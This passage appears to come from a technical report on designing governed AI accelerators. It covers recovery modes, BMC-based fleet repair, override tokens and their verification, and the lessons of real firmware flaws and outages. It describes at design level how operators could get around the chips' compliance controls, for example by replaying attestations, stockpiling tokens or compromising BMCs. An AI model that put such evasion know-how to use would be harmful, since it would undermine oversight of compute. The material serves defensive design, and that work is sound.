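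Automatic entry alone would not be enough for a governed chip. If a faulty ruleset boots normally but rejects every correction, the boot ROM detects no fault and does not request a new image. Staff need some way to force the chip into recovery mode, or it will remain locked.

Forced entry also allows the repeated voltage attacks described in section 1. But an operator can make a boot fail anyway, so banning forced entry would mainly hurt honest operators. Slowing down repeated attempts would be more useful. The Open Compute Project already allows a device to take a long and variable time to reset after it detects an unexpected path through its code, which makes attacks that depend on precise timing harder.

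A governed chip could impose a similar wait after each failed verification. With a five-minute wait, 10,000 attempts on one chip would take about 35 days, while a technician who sent the wrong file by mistake would lose only five minutes. An operator could still try many chips at once, and the wait would not stop an attack that succeeds the first time. The chip should wait only after a failure, because a delay before every attempt would slow each start of a streaming chip.

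### Which keys and versions it accepts

The Open Compute Project forbids manufacturers to keep recovery keys, master unlock keys or backdoor keys, even if they are stored in a safe and used only when everything else has failed. Such a key could open every chip of a given model, so one theft would compromise all of them. Recovery mode is safer if it accepts only the keys already used to approve ordinary updates.

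Other parts of the same standard would be dangerous on a governed chip. The Open Compute Project wants customers to be able to take full control of their devices, with their keys replacing the manufacturer's or at least taking priority. This protects a cloud company from its suppliers, but it would let the operator of a governed chip sign firmware that omits the rules. The rule authority's approval would have to remain mandatory no matter who bought the chip.

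Caliptra's two signatures come close to what a governed chip needs. Once the fuses contain the fingerprint of an owner's key, the chip refuses firmware unless both the manufacturer and the owner have signed it. A governed chip could reserve the second signature for the rule authority. It would still need to support k-of-n approval, where at least k of the n key holders must sign. If the boot ROM checked only the manufacturer's signature and left the other checks to the firmware it loads, the manufacturer could sign firmware that skips them. So the boot ROM would have to count the signatures itself, or the key holders would have to produce a joint signature that the boot ROM can check as one.

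Caliptra has an optional feature that lets an owner install a signing key without burning it into fuses. The chip stores the key in a record sealed with a secret unique to that chip, and if the record is corrupted, the MCU's boot ROM can accept a backup from the management controller. For catastrophic cases, CHIPS Alliance also describes a vendor master key, which it calls the "Highest privilege key in the system". Such a key is hard to reconcile with the Open Compute Project's ban on recovery keys. On a governed chip, anyone who could use it to change whose signatures the chip accepts would in effect hold an override key.

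The version limit should apply in recovery mode too. In Caliptra, each increase in the minimum version uses up part of a permanent counter. CHIPS Alliance requires this counter to reach at least 64 and expects manufacturers to use it sparingly. A rule authority that raised the minimum every month would exhaust a counter of 64 in five years and four months. This is another reason to leave the minimum unchanged for ordinary bug fixes, as section 2 suggested.

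Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off the version limit, for manufacturers who prefer to manage old versions elsewhere. The specification lets the manufacturer set this fuse in the factory or leave it settable in the field. A governed chip should not have this option. If it did, the fuse's state would at least appear in Caliptra's attestations, so other parties could see whether the limit was off.

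The Open Compute Project lets devices use separate version limits for recovery firmware and working firmware. This would suit the repair-only image recommended in section 2. The authority could raise the limit for working firmware as soon as it tightens a rule, and leave older repair images usable unless they have a security flaw. If both types shared one limit, a rule change could make every repair image technicians have stored unusable.

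Revoking a signing key can have the same effect, so the authority should distribute newly signed repair images before it revokes the old key. The authority also can't keep revoking keys forever, because the Open Compute Project requires one valid key to remain, so the last key in the series is permanent. If someone stole that key, the chip would keep accepting firmware the thief signed with it.

### What controls the chip before its rules load

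While a governed chip waits for an image, its guarantee processor isn't running and no ruleset is in force. The AI chip therefore has to be disabled by default. Caliptra uses a suitable arrangement for its own MCU, which can't run its main firmware until the Core has approved the code and set a particular hardware bit. The Core can send similar signals to other parts of the chip, and CHIPS Alliance suggests that manufacturers connect these signals to circuits that block unapproved code.

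A governed AI chip should also stay blocked until the guarantee processor has started and loaded a valid ruleset, because approval of the chip's firmware shows only that the firmware is genuine. The block should return if the guarantee processor later crashes or resets. Otherwise an operator could start the chip properly, push the guarantee processor into recovery mode and keep using the chip without supervision.

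Caliptra's firmware checks don't involve the date, so its boot ROM would accept an expired ruleset if the version number was high enough. The guarantee processor would have to check the expiry date and the operating licence later in the boot, once it had a reliable clock.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

The whole recovery path depends on the boot ROM being correct. The boot ROM cannot be changed, which protects it from attackers but also prevents the manufacturer from correcting it. Backslash's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code* says that security flaws in such code "can never be fixed" on systems already in use. Two well-known flaws in consumer devices were in the recovery mode itself.

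In 2018, security researchers disclosed CVE-2018-6242, a flaw in the USB recovery mode of Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor and some related chips. The boot ROM did not properly limit the length of a data transfer that the connected computer requested, so data could overflow into memory that the boot ROM was using. This happened before the signature check, which allowed someone with physical access to run unsigned code. The best-known affected product was the Nintendo Switch console. Software updates could not repair consoles already sold, though later units contained corrected chips.

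Apple had a similar problem with checkm8, which a researcher published in 2019. The flaw, listed by the CERT Coordination Center as VU#941987, affected Apple's A5 to A11 processors, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X and in many other devices. The USB code in the boot ROM could keep using memory after releasing it because it did not clear its pointer to that memory. An attacker again needed physical access, and the unauthorised code did not by itself survive a restart. Apple could add protections to later stages of the software, but only newer processors removed the flaw.

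Many of the people who used these two flaws owned the devices and wanted to run software the manufacturer had forbidden. The operator of a governed chip would be in much the same position, but with far more money and perhaps thousands of chips.

Caliptra's recovery interface avoids some of the complexity of USB and handles much of its messaging in hardware, but it still relies on sizes supplied by an untrusted sender. CHIPS Alliance warns that when a chip loads several images in a row, its firmware must wait for a signal to clear before starting the next one. Otherwise, it may read the previous image's size and prepare to copy the wrong number of bytes. Because this code runs before verification, much can depend on such small details, though there is no sign that this one has caused a vulnerability in Caliptra.

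A flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM became public in August 2026 as CVE-2026-11835. It affects live updates, in which the Core changes its firmware without a full restart, but not the loading of recovery images. During a live update, the MCU gives the Core the new firmware's memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) explains that the boot ROM did not check that this address was inside the area reserved for the firmware. The firmware could therefore be in memory where an attacker could change it after the Core verified it but before the Core loaded it. The Open Compute Project's rules are meant to prevent this kind of error by having a boot ROM copy the image into protected internal memory before checking it.

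The flaw is especially serious for governance because it also defeats attestation. The chip still reports the hash of the firmware it verified, so an inspector requesting a signed report would see an approved version while the chip ran something else.

NVD lists versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of the Core's boot ROM as affected when manufacturers use it with the MCU, but lists no commercial products. The Caliptra project rated the severity at 5.6 out of 10, partly because an attacker must first take control of the MCU's firmware and have access to suitable unprotected memory. An outside review by NCC Group (2023) covered a boot ROM from well before the affected versions. NCC Group spent 30 person-days testing Caliptra and confirmed that the project had correctly fixed every reported problem.

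OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists version 2.1.1 as both affected and fixed, so it is unclear which release first contained a repair. A manufacturer that has not yet produced its chips can use corrected code. For finished chips, the realistic defence is to stop attackers from meeting the conditions for the attack by keeping the MCU's firmware secure and, where the hardware allows, restricting access to the memory involved. Installing the fix for CVE-2026-5818 (the flaw in updatable code from section 2) and raising the version limit would close one way of taking over the MCU, but the flaw in the boot ROM would remain.

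Manufacturers can also plan for errors by letting a boot ROM apply small signed patches at startup. Backslash rates this as moderately effective. A patch can fix flawed code only if that code runs after the patch loads, and the patch mechanism adds another way to change the chip's most trusted code. On a governed chip, patches would need the same approval as a ruleset, and attestations would need to show which patches were active.

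The better protection is to put as little as possible in the boot ROM. CHIPS Alliance makes this argument about ownership changes, which require complicated code to burn fuses and communicate with other machines. Putting that code in the boot ROM protects it from tampering, but fixing a bug would then require new hardware, so CHIPS Alliance also lets manufacturers put it in updatable firmware. The boot ROM of a governed chip could likewise do no more than receive one small image, verify it and start it. That image could contain the more complicated recovery tools, and the authority could replace it if someone found a flaw.

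## Reaching locked machines through the server's management controller

In a data centre, the machine that sends a repair image to a locked chip is usually the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). BMCs could let a few people repair thousands of locked accelerators remotely in a working day, instead of technicians having to visit every server. But the BMC belongs to the operator, and BMC firmware has a poor security record, so a governed chip should accept what a BMC delivers without relying on the BMC to verify it.

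### What a BMC can do while the server is down

A BMC works even when the server is switched off, according to CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency. Slides from a talk at the security conference Black Hat (2026) show that a BMC has its own memory and flash storage, which run on auxiliary power, the small supply that stays on as long as the server has a live power cable. The BMC therefore keeps running when the main processor has crashed, but it shuts down if the rack loses power.

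Through the BMC, staff can turn the server on and off, use its screen and keyboard remotely, update its firmware, and start it from a disk image that appears as a USB drive. Slides from DEF CON, a hacking conference, describe these functions as "the official backdoors for important systems". A BMC also monitors the server's sensors and lets staff read its logs, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*.

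For governed accelerators, a repair through BMCs might go as follows:

1. The operator's management software asks every BMC which accelerators have stopped. Each BMC reads the recovery status of its chips and collects their logs.
2. Staff sort the chips by fault. If each enclosure has a separate tamper indicator and the BMC can read it, nobody has to walk to the rack to find out which chips are write-offs.
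3. The BMC resets the chips that need it, cutting and restoring their power if necessary.
4. It sends a signed repair image to each chip in recovery mode. Chips whose firmware still runs may only need a corrected ruleset or a new licence.
5. Each chip verifies what it has received and starts. The BMC then passes the chip's new attestation to the rule authority.

Some BMCs can also write directly to the flash memory that holds a server's firmware, which is useful when the main processor can't run. On a governed accelerator, the same access would let whoever controls the BMC erase both firmware banks and the last-resort copy. Signature checks would stop altered code from running, but they couldn't restore an erased image. A safer design would have the BMC pass images to the chip, which would then write them to its own storage.

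### The management network

A BMC can have its own network port or share the server's ordinary network card. The Black Hat slides show both connections on one BMC chip, with the dedicated port marked as optional. Dedicated ports let an operator build a separate management network, with its own cables and switches, that staff enter through a guarded gateway. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* notes that management software can then handle large numbers of servers remotely. A shared port saves a cable, but a broken network card or a badly configured switch may cut off both the server and its BMC.

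The server manufacturer Supermicro calls an isolated private network the industry's best practice, but acknowledges that it reduces exposure without eliminating it. CISA lists network segmentation among the precautions organisations often overlook. Isolation also does little to protect the BMC from software on the server itself, which can reach it from inside the machine. On the chip in the Black Hat slides, one of the internal channels to the BMC requires no authentication from the server.

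Most BMCs are soldered to the motherboard. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard for putting server management and security functions on a plug-in module instead. Petrie and Aarne explain that operators can replace this module without replacing the motherboard, for instance when a security problem requires new hardware, and that manufacturers can use the same module on different boards. The control module in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized system with 72 GPUs, is mostly compatible with the standard. It is slightly smaller but has the same electrical interfaces.

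A replaceable module makes recovery easier. A BMC runs firmware, so its own updates can fail, and with a DC-SCM a technician could restore the recovery channel by plugging in a spare. But the operator could just as easily plug in a module of their own design. Unless the module is inside the secure enclosure, the governed chip has to be designed as if any device could be connected to it.

### How much time BMCs could save

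Suppose a bad update locks 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers. The figures here are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has had to repair such a fleet. If ten technicians each visit 250 servers and spend 20 minutes per server walking to it, attaching a storage device and waiting for a restart, the repair takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. If BMCs repair 100 servers at a time and each group takes 15 minutes, the 25 groups take a little over 6 hours. The operator would need about 133 technicians to match that by hand.

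If every accelerator starts work again as soon as its server is repaired, the manual repair results in about 840,000 idle accelerator-hours in total and the BMC repair in about 65,000.

Fifteen minutes is realistic only if the repair image is small. At roughly 50 kilobytes per second, the speed implied by Sampath's figures, sending a 200-kilobyte image to eight chips one after another takes about half a minute, while a 20-megabyte image would take 53 minutes. This is another reason for the two-stage loading described in section 3.

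The comparison also leaves out the time needed to find the fault and get a correction signed. If several governments need a week to approve a new ruleset, BMCs save three days out of about ten. They save a larger share of the recovery time when a signed repair image already exists.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike caused a failure of this kind on ordinary computers when it sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

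The update contained configuration data and no program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new data made the software examine a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A validation tool also expected 21 inputs, so it had approved the data. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position. A ruleset is also data that firmware interprets, so a badly formed one could crash a guarantee processor even if nobody had changed its firmware.

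Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update protected machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed again on restarting, before they could download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. The tool described in Microsoft's *New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices* automated part of this work. Staff could start a machine from a USB stick or a repair server on the same section of the network, but they might still have to type a recovery key for BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption.

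TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage itself prevented some organisations from accessing those keys. The CyberWire notes that a key may have been stored on one of the affected systems.

Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers manually, its chief executive said in an interview quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). At 20 minutes each, that would take about 13,300 hours of work. After restarting the machines, staff had to synchronise applications so that they worked together again, Fortune (2024) reported. CrowdStrike corrected its mistake at the source in little more than an hour, but customers' machines took much longer to recover. By its count, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the mistake.

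BMCs could have shortened some of this work. A server with a working BMC can boot from a repair image over the network, and staff can type the disk key through the remote console. But most office computers don't have a BMC, and having one would not have helped anyone whose disk keys were on a crashed machine.

### Facebook, October 2021

A separate recovery channel can fail at the same time as the main one. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook's normal and out-of-band access were both down, so it had to send engineers to the data centres (Facebook, 2021).

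The engineers then had to get past Facebook's security. The buildings are hard to enter, and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted more than five hours, according to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021). ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, listed the lack of an out-of-band network as one of the outage's four root causes.

A safety mechanism made the outage worse. Facebook had set up the servers that translate its web addresses to withdraw from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that their own connection was faulty. When every data centre became unreachable, all of these servers withdrew, even though they still worked. Facebook's engineers also lost many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate, because those tools relied on the same address system. A governed chip that stops when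 it can't reach the licensing authority would behave much like these servers, and every such chip could stop at once.

Facebook still judged the strict security worthwhile, accepting slower recovery from a rare event for better everyday protection. The same trade-off seems reasonable for governed chips, provided the operator knows in advance how long recovery could take.

### Keeping the recovery channel independent

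Both outages support the rule that a recovery channel must not depend on anything whose failure it is supposed to repair. In one outage, some of the keys needed to repair crashed computers were stored on computers that had also crashed. In the other, Facebook's backup access failed together with the network it was meant to restore.

For a fleet of governed accelerators, the rule has several practical consequences:

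- The management network needs its own switches and its own connection out of the building.
- Staff need a copy of the BMC addresses and passwords that they can read when the company's login system is down.
- The site should keep signed repair images in local storage, on a server that doesn't use governed accelerators.
- The chip should accept a repair image or a new licence even when its current licence has expired, since otherwise an expired licence would block its own replacement.

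The rule also counts against using the DC-SCM as the guarantee processor, an option Petrie and Aarne consider because manufacturers could replace it fairly easily without disrupting the accelerator's main work, and it already has access to information such as power use. They note that it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Also, if one module both enforces the rules and delivers repairs, a fault in its firmware could lock the accelerators and cut off the way to unlock them. A designer who chose this arrangement would need a second recovery route, such as a port inside the server where a technician could connect a laptop.

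Independent channels can also restore service too quickly. Facebook saw power use in individual data centres fall by tens of megawatts and feared that a sudden rise back to normal would endanger equipment, from electrical systems to caches. BMCs could in principle repair all 2,500 servers in the example at once, in 15 minutes, but 20,000 accelerators might then resume work at almost the same time. Repairing the servers in groups of 100 takes longer but puts less strain on the power supply, and it lets staff stop if the repair image turns out to be faulty too.

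### Supermicro's repeated fixes

Administrators can reach thousands of servers through their BMCs, and an attacker who breaks in can do the same. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and developed nine working exploits for them.

One series of flaws affected the verification of signatures on new firmware, the check that matters most for recovery. In January 2025, Supermicro published a fix for one of these flaws, CVE-2024-10237, which Nvidia's team had found. It let an attacker with administrative access to a BMC install malicious firmware despite the signature check. The attacker could then gain lasting control of both the BMC and the server's main operating system.

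Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, found a way around the fix. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes this bypass, CVE-2025-7937, and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, CVE-2025-6198. The second flaw also defeated a root-of-trust feature meant to protect the BMC's firmware. Supermicro issued fixes for both in September 2025.

Binarly bypassed those fixes too. The new flaws are CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, and Supermicro released patches in January 2026. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* classifies CVE-2025-12006 as improper verification of a cryptographic signature and includes an assessment from the same month that lists no known exploitation.

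Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that the latest patches fix the problem, after three rounds of patching over more than a year. Two weaknesses remained on the boards he examined. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, though other checks now block a return to the vulnerable versions. On one board, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control might be able to bypass them. In July 2026 Supermicro disclosed a different BMC flaw that lets an authorised user run arbitrary code, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026*.

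Supermicro lists signed firmware, rollback protection and compliance with NIST's resiliency guidelines among the security features of its recent servers. Buyers evidently can't tell much from such a list about whether the code behind the features is correct. The case also shows that a signature check can be slow to fix even when the manufacturer is working on it and outside experts are testing each attempt.

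### AMI's authentication flaw

The Supermicro attacks required administrative access to the BMC. CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software, let outsiders obtain that access. AMI supplies BMC software to other manufacturers, and SecurityWeek reports that the flaw affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* classifies it as a remotely exploitable authentication bypass by spoofing. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

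AMI released patches in March 2025. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities because it had evidence that attackers were using it, and gave federal agencies three weeks to act. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw, says that an attacker could change firmware, permanently damage hardware by raising its voltage, or restart servers in an endless loop that operators couldn't stop remotely. It describes a scenario in which thousands of servers are caught in such a loop, though no attack on that scale is known. This kind of attack would be a serious problem for governed chips, because an attacker could use a BMC that controls the chips' voltage to destroy them over a network. Petrie and colleagues avoid this danger by keeping the tamper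 response out of remote reach. The voltage regulators, or at least hardware limits on them, should therefore be inside the enclosure.

An operator under attack may also have to disconnect the management network, so repair by hand has to remain possible, even if it takes 83 hours.

### Carrying repairs without approving them

The operator of governed accelerators already has the BMC's administrator password, while an outside attacker has to break in. If governed chips had relied on Supermicro's BMCs to check repair images, an operator could have used the flaws above to install firmware that enforces no rules. Flawless BMC code would not remove the risk, because an operator with time and a workshop could replace the BMC.

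The BMC should therefore carry signed images, licences and override tokens, but have no authority to approve them. The governed chip should check every signature itself, using keys and code that the BMC can't change. An operator who takes over the BMC then can't create new permissions, and a flaw in BMC firmware may cause reliability problems for the operator but doesn't provide a way around the rules.

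The baseboard management controller (BMC) can also let an operator bypass approval in less obvious ways. If the chip takes the date from the BMC, the operator could do this by setting the date back. A pin that forces recovery mode may be meant to prove that someone is standing at the machine, but if it is wired to the BMC, anyone with the password can trigger it remotely. The chip should treat that signal only as a request to start recovery. The BMC also shouldn't be able to release the AI chip before the chip's ruleset has loaded, or lower the minimum firmware version.

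The rule authority could instead have its own BMC, sealed inside the enclosure. It could then deliver repairs without the operator's help and check directly whether a chip had failed. But the authority would have a powerful remote connection into someone else's data centre, and a hacker who stole its credentials might reach every governed chip in the world. Petrie and Aarne's design goals rule out backdoors for surveillance or control, and a state would be unlikely to accept one in its own machines. Leaving the BMC with the operator and trusting it with very little is probably easier to agree on.

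Even if the BMC can't approve anything, the operator could still use it to withhold updates. Withholding a repair mostly hurts the operator, but withholding an update that tightens the rules would keep the old rules in force until the chip's licence or update deadline expired. The operator could also reset chips at will, which would force the fallback described in section 2.

An operator could use the baseboard management controller (BMC) to send false reports, for example by replaying an attestation that a chip signed last month, when it was running approved firmware. To prevent this, the authority should send a fresh random number with each request and require the chip to include it in the signed reply. This check fails when a chip has no working firmware and so can't sign anything. An operator could exploit this by resetting a thousand healthy chips, holding them in recovery mode and presenting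 the BMC's logs as proof of a disaster. Those logs come from a machine the operator controls, so they are useful for finding faults but weak evidence for granting an override.

The operator could also store a valid override token on the BMC and deliver it months after the emergency, or send copies to thousands of chips that never had a fault. The signature prevents changes to the token but doesn't prevent either of these uses. The signed message therefore has to specify when and on which chips the token is valid, and each chip has to enforce those limits.

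## What an override token should permit, and how the chip checks it

An override token should permit only the weakest override that gets the chip working, on named chips, for a limited amount of use. Overrides range from a few more days on an expired licence to letting an engineer read and change everything inside the chip. If one kind of token permitted all of them, every operator with an expired licence would receive the means to remove the chip's rules. The chip has to enforce the token's limits itself, because the token reaches it through machines that the operator controls.

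### Five overrides, from weakest to strongest

The table lists five possible overrides, roughly ordered by how much of the governance system they bypass. None of them can restore a chip whose tamper response has fired.

| Override | Lockdown it could cure | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the last approved ruleset | A faulty rule that arrived with the latest version | Any loophole that the latest version closed |
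| Extend the operating licence | An expired licence | More time under the current rules after the authority meant the chip to stop |
| Drop to the baseline ruleset | A faulty rule or an expired licence | Whatever the baseline permits |
| Suspend enforcement for a fixed time | A faulty rule or an expired licence | Unrestricted use, including very large training runs, until the time runs out |
| Open full debug access | None directly, though engineers could use it to diagnose a boot failure or a faulty rule | Access to the chip's internal state, and perhaps a lasting way around the rules |

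The order is approximate. An operator who wants to train a very large model would gain more from a licence extension than from a baseline that allows only small clusters. But an extension leaves every current rule in force, while the baseline replaces them.

Reinstalling the last approved ruleset may not need a token. As section 2 noted, an authority can sign the old code again under a higher version number, and the chip will treat it as an ordinary update. A token that made the chip ignore its version limit would be riskier, because it might let in even older releases. If a chip accepts such tokens, each one should identify a single version by its hash. The baseline also needs no token if the designers made it permanently available.

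Suspending enforcement is a much bigger step. Doing so on 20,000 accelerators for 72 hours gives the operator 1.44 million accelerator-hours without limits. A token could reduce the danger by suspending only the faulty rule, such as a computation limit whose counter counts work twice. The guarantee processor should also keep recording and signing what the chip does during the suspension, so that an authority could discover misuse afterwards, though it couldn't undo a finished training run.

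Debug access is the strongest override, but it is the least useful in an emergency because it doesn't get a chip working again. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that some of Caliptra's security states give an outside operator "full invasive capabilities" by design, for debugging or failure analysis. Debug settings can expose the unencrypted data of any customer using the chip, so Caliptra has to include them in its attestations. If a bad update locks a whole fleet, engineers need to examine only a few of the chips, preferably at a site the operator doesn't control, and the rest can wait for the fix.

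CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) also describes a state that opens all test and debug functions on chips that customers return to the manufacturer. Entering it requires a secret token and a signal on a physical pin. A manufacturer can permanently disable this state before shipping a chip, which seems right for governed accelerators. Caliptra's other route to debug access would remain available, and it is the closest existing model for an override token.

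### Caliptra's challenge and response

The route is called production debug unlock, and it works on finished chips in customers' hands. According to CHIPS Alliance, the exchange goes as follows:

1. Someone sets a pin before the chip starts, to signal that they intend to debug it. Caliptra's hardware erases the secrets from which the chip derives its identity keys before it opens any debug interface.
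2. The engineer's equipment requests an unlock level. By default there are eight, each with its own signing keys.
3. The chip replies with its 32-byte device identifier and a challenge, which is a fresh 48-byte random number.
4. Whoever holds the keys for that level signs a message containing the identifier, the level and the challenge. The equipment returns the message with two public keys and two signatures, one of a conventional kind and one designed to withstand quantum computers. The complete token is 7,500 bytes long.
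5. The boot ROM checks the token's length and level. It then hashes the public keys, compares the result with the fingerprint stored for that level, and verifies both signatures.
6. If everything passes, the boot ROM sets a signal for the approved level. The chip's manufacturer decides what most of the levels open.

Each token works only once, because the chip issues a different random challenge next time. Separate keys for each level would suit a governed chip well, because people authorised to extend licences could not sign a suspension.

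The pin is less useful for governance. It stops a remote hacker from starting the procedure through software alone, but it doesn't stop an operator, who has physical access to the chip and can set the pin.

Caliptra also protects the key fingerprints while the chip starts. Its companion microcontroller (MCU) copies them from fuses into registers and then locks the registers. Another part of the chip could alter them before the lock, so CHIPS Alliance requires the MCU to compare the locked registers with the fuses and halt if they differ.

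A governed chip would need override tokens that expire and require k-of-n approval. Caliptra's token has no expiry field, and both of its signatures come from one authority using two algorithms.

### The fields and the order of checks

An override token for a governed chip would therefore contain the chip's identity, its fresh challenge, the scope of the override, an expiry and the signatures. The chip could check them in this order:

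1. The token must have exactly the expected length and format, and any unused bytes must be zero. This keeps malformed data away from the more complicated code that follows.
2. The scope must be an override that this chip supports and for which it holds key fingerprints. Because the key holders sign the scope, an operator can't turn a licence extension into a suspension.
3. The device identity must match the chip's own, so that an operator can't use one chip's token on another.
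4. The challenge must match the random number that the chip most recently issued and has not yet used. This prevents an operator from reusing an old token or collecting tokens in advance.
5. The expiry must be a positive amount of use, below a fixed maximum for that scope. Even if key holders make a mistake or give in to pressure, they can't grant a permanent suspension.
6. At least k different key holders must have signed all the fields above. The chip has to count key holders and not just signatures, or one of them could sign k times.
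7. The chip deletes the challenge and records the override in its log, and only then applies it. If it applied the override first, a power cut at the wrong moment might leave the challenge valid for a second use.

The chip should not act on anything in the token until it has verified the signatures. The earlier checks quickly reject obvious errors, but anyone can write a message with the right identity and challenge.

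A chip can also prevent reuse without a challenge. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes licences that contain a chip's identity, a number of clock cycles and a licence number. The chip accepts a licence only if its licence number is higher than any it has used before. The operator can obtain these licences ahead of time, which is convenient for routine renewals. But the chip has to store the last number in memory that the operator can't rewrite, and Petrie estimates that the chip's fuses may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. An operator might also stockpile licences in case the authority stops issuing them.

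Overrides should be rare, and stockpiling them would be especially harmful, so the challenge is the better choice. Its drawback is that, during an emergency, someone has to get the challenge to the key holders and bring the token back. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests satellite links or physical storage devices for such exchanges when the network is down.

Key holders may also take hours or days to respond, and the chip may restart in the meantime. If the challenge exists only in working memory, the restart erases it and the token no longer works. The chip maker Silicon Labs stores the challenge for its debug tokens in flash memory, encrypted so that only the device that created it can decrypt it. A governed chip would also need a one-way counter that permanently invalidates each used challenge, because an operator might otherwise restore an old copy of the flash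 contents and use the token again.

### Flaws in Caliptra's debug unlock

Caliptra's maintainers fixed several flaws in this mechanism in 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-11836, was that Caliptra did not properly check that a token belonged to the chip receiving it. A valid token issued for one device could therefore unlock another that accepted the same unlock keys.

The flaw's practical impact is narrow, and OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) rates its severity at 1.8 out of 10. An attacker needs access to the service that signs unlock tokens. The challenge still prevents the reuse of old tokens, and the attacker can't use the flaw to unlock devices outside the group that shares the same keys. But the owner can no longer limit an approval to one device within that group.

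For a governed chip, that ability matters much more. The group might include every governed accelerator in a country, and the operator would have a legitimate reason to contact the signing service. Key holders might approve a suspension for eight accelerators in a hospital and find that it had taken effect in a training cluster. Giving each batch of chips its own keys would make the groups smaller. Petrie recommends this for licences, to limit the damage if someone steals a key.

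The list of checks in the boot ROM's documentation omits comparing the token's identifier with the chip's own. It also omits comparing the challenge, although the code evidently compared it. A specification for override tokens should list every comparison. Better still, the chip could fill in its own identifier and challenge when it reconstructs the message to verify. A token for another chip would then fail the signature check even if a programmer forgot to compare the fields.

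OSV lists several versions of Caliptra's boot ROM as affected, along with updatable firmware. Nobody can fix the boot ROM in chips already made.

The other flaws come from a list of Caliptra bugs that MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) compiled in *MJOLNIR* to test an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. These flaws have no published advisory or severity rating, and the list includes bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable on real hardware.

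The most instructive flaw was that Caliptra could accept a debug unlock when the fuse that should hold the fingerprint of the unlock keys had never been programmed or had been erased. If that fuse is blank, nobody should be able to authorise the unlock. A governed chip might well have no keys for some overrides, for instance because a treaty rules out suspensions, and the chip must then reject those overrides. Manufacturers should test chips with blank and erased fuses as well as correctly programmed ones.

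In another bug, Caliptra hashed the token's public keys while they were still in a shared mailbox, so other parts of the chip could change them between the check and their use. CVE-2026-11835, the boot ROM flaw in section 3, had a similar cause. A governed chip should first copy the whole token into private memory, then check and use only that copy.

Caliptra can perform the unlock in either its boot ROM or its ordinary firmware. MacDonald and colleagues report that the firmware version left out a hardware bit indicating that an unlock was in progress. Two implementations of one procedure can easily end up different like this, which is a reason to have only one.

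Caliptra also failed to stop its watchdog timer after a successful unlock, so the timer could presumably restart the chip during a debugging session. On a governed chip, a bug like this could cut off a legitimate override during an emergency. Tests should therefore continue well after the chip accepts a token.

### Checking the token below the locked firmware

If a faulty ruleset has crashed the guarantee processor, code in the same firmware can't check an override token. A ruleset that runs but wrongly rejects every correction might also reject the token. The checking code therefore has to run before the locked firmware does, using keys and memory that the locked firmware can't change.

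Silicon Labs puts the check in a first-stage bootloader that nobody can modify. The bootloader sets a debug lock that accepts only one change after each restart, so a new token takes effect only when the device restarts, and software that runs later can't reopen the lock. Similarly, if the record of who owns the chip is damaged, the boot ROM in Caliptra's MCU can require a valid response to a challenge before it continues.

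A check in the boot ROM works even when all the updatable firmware has failed, but a flaw in it can't be patched, as CVE-2026-11836 shows. A compromise is to put the check in the small repair image from section 3, which the authority can replace. The image would check the token and record the result in a register that later code can't change.

This would also let a single checker handle every override. The ordinary firmware still works after a licence expires and could check an extension, but it would need a second implementation of the checker. Restarting into the repair image avoids this and takes only a few minutes, during which a chip without a licence would probably be idle anyway.

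An instruction to suspend one rule comes too late if the ruleset crashes as soon as it loads. The repair image therefore has to be able to start the guarantee processor without that ruleset, or with a simpler one. The processor still has to measure use and keep records in this reduced mode, which designers would need to prepare in advance.

### Expiry without a trusted clock

A token that is valid until 31 March works only if the chip can determine the date. A locked chip may have lost contact with every trusted time source, and section 4 explained why it shouldn't accept the date from the server's management controller. The chip can instead measure how much it is used.

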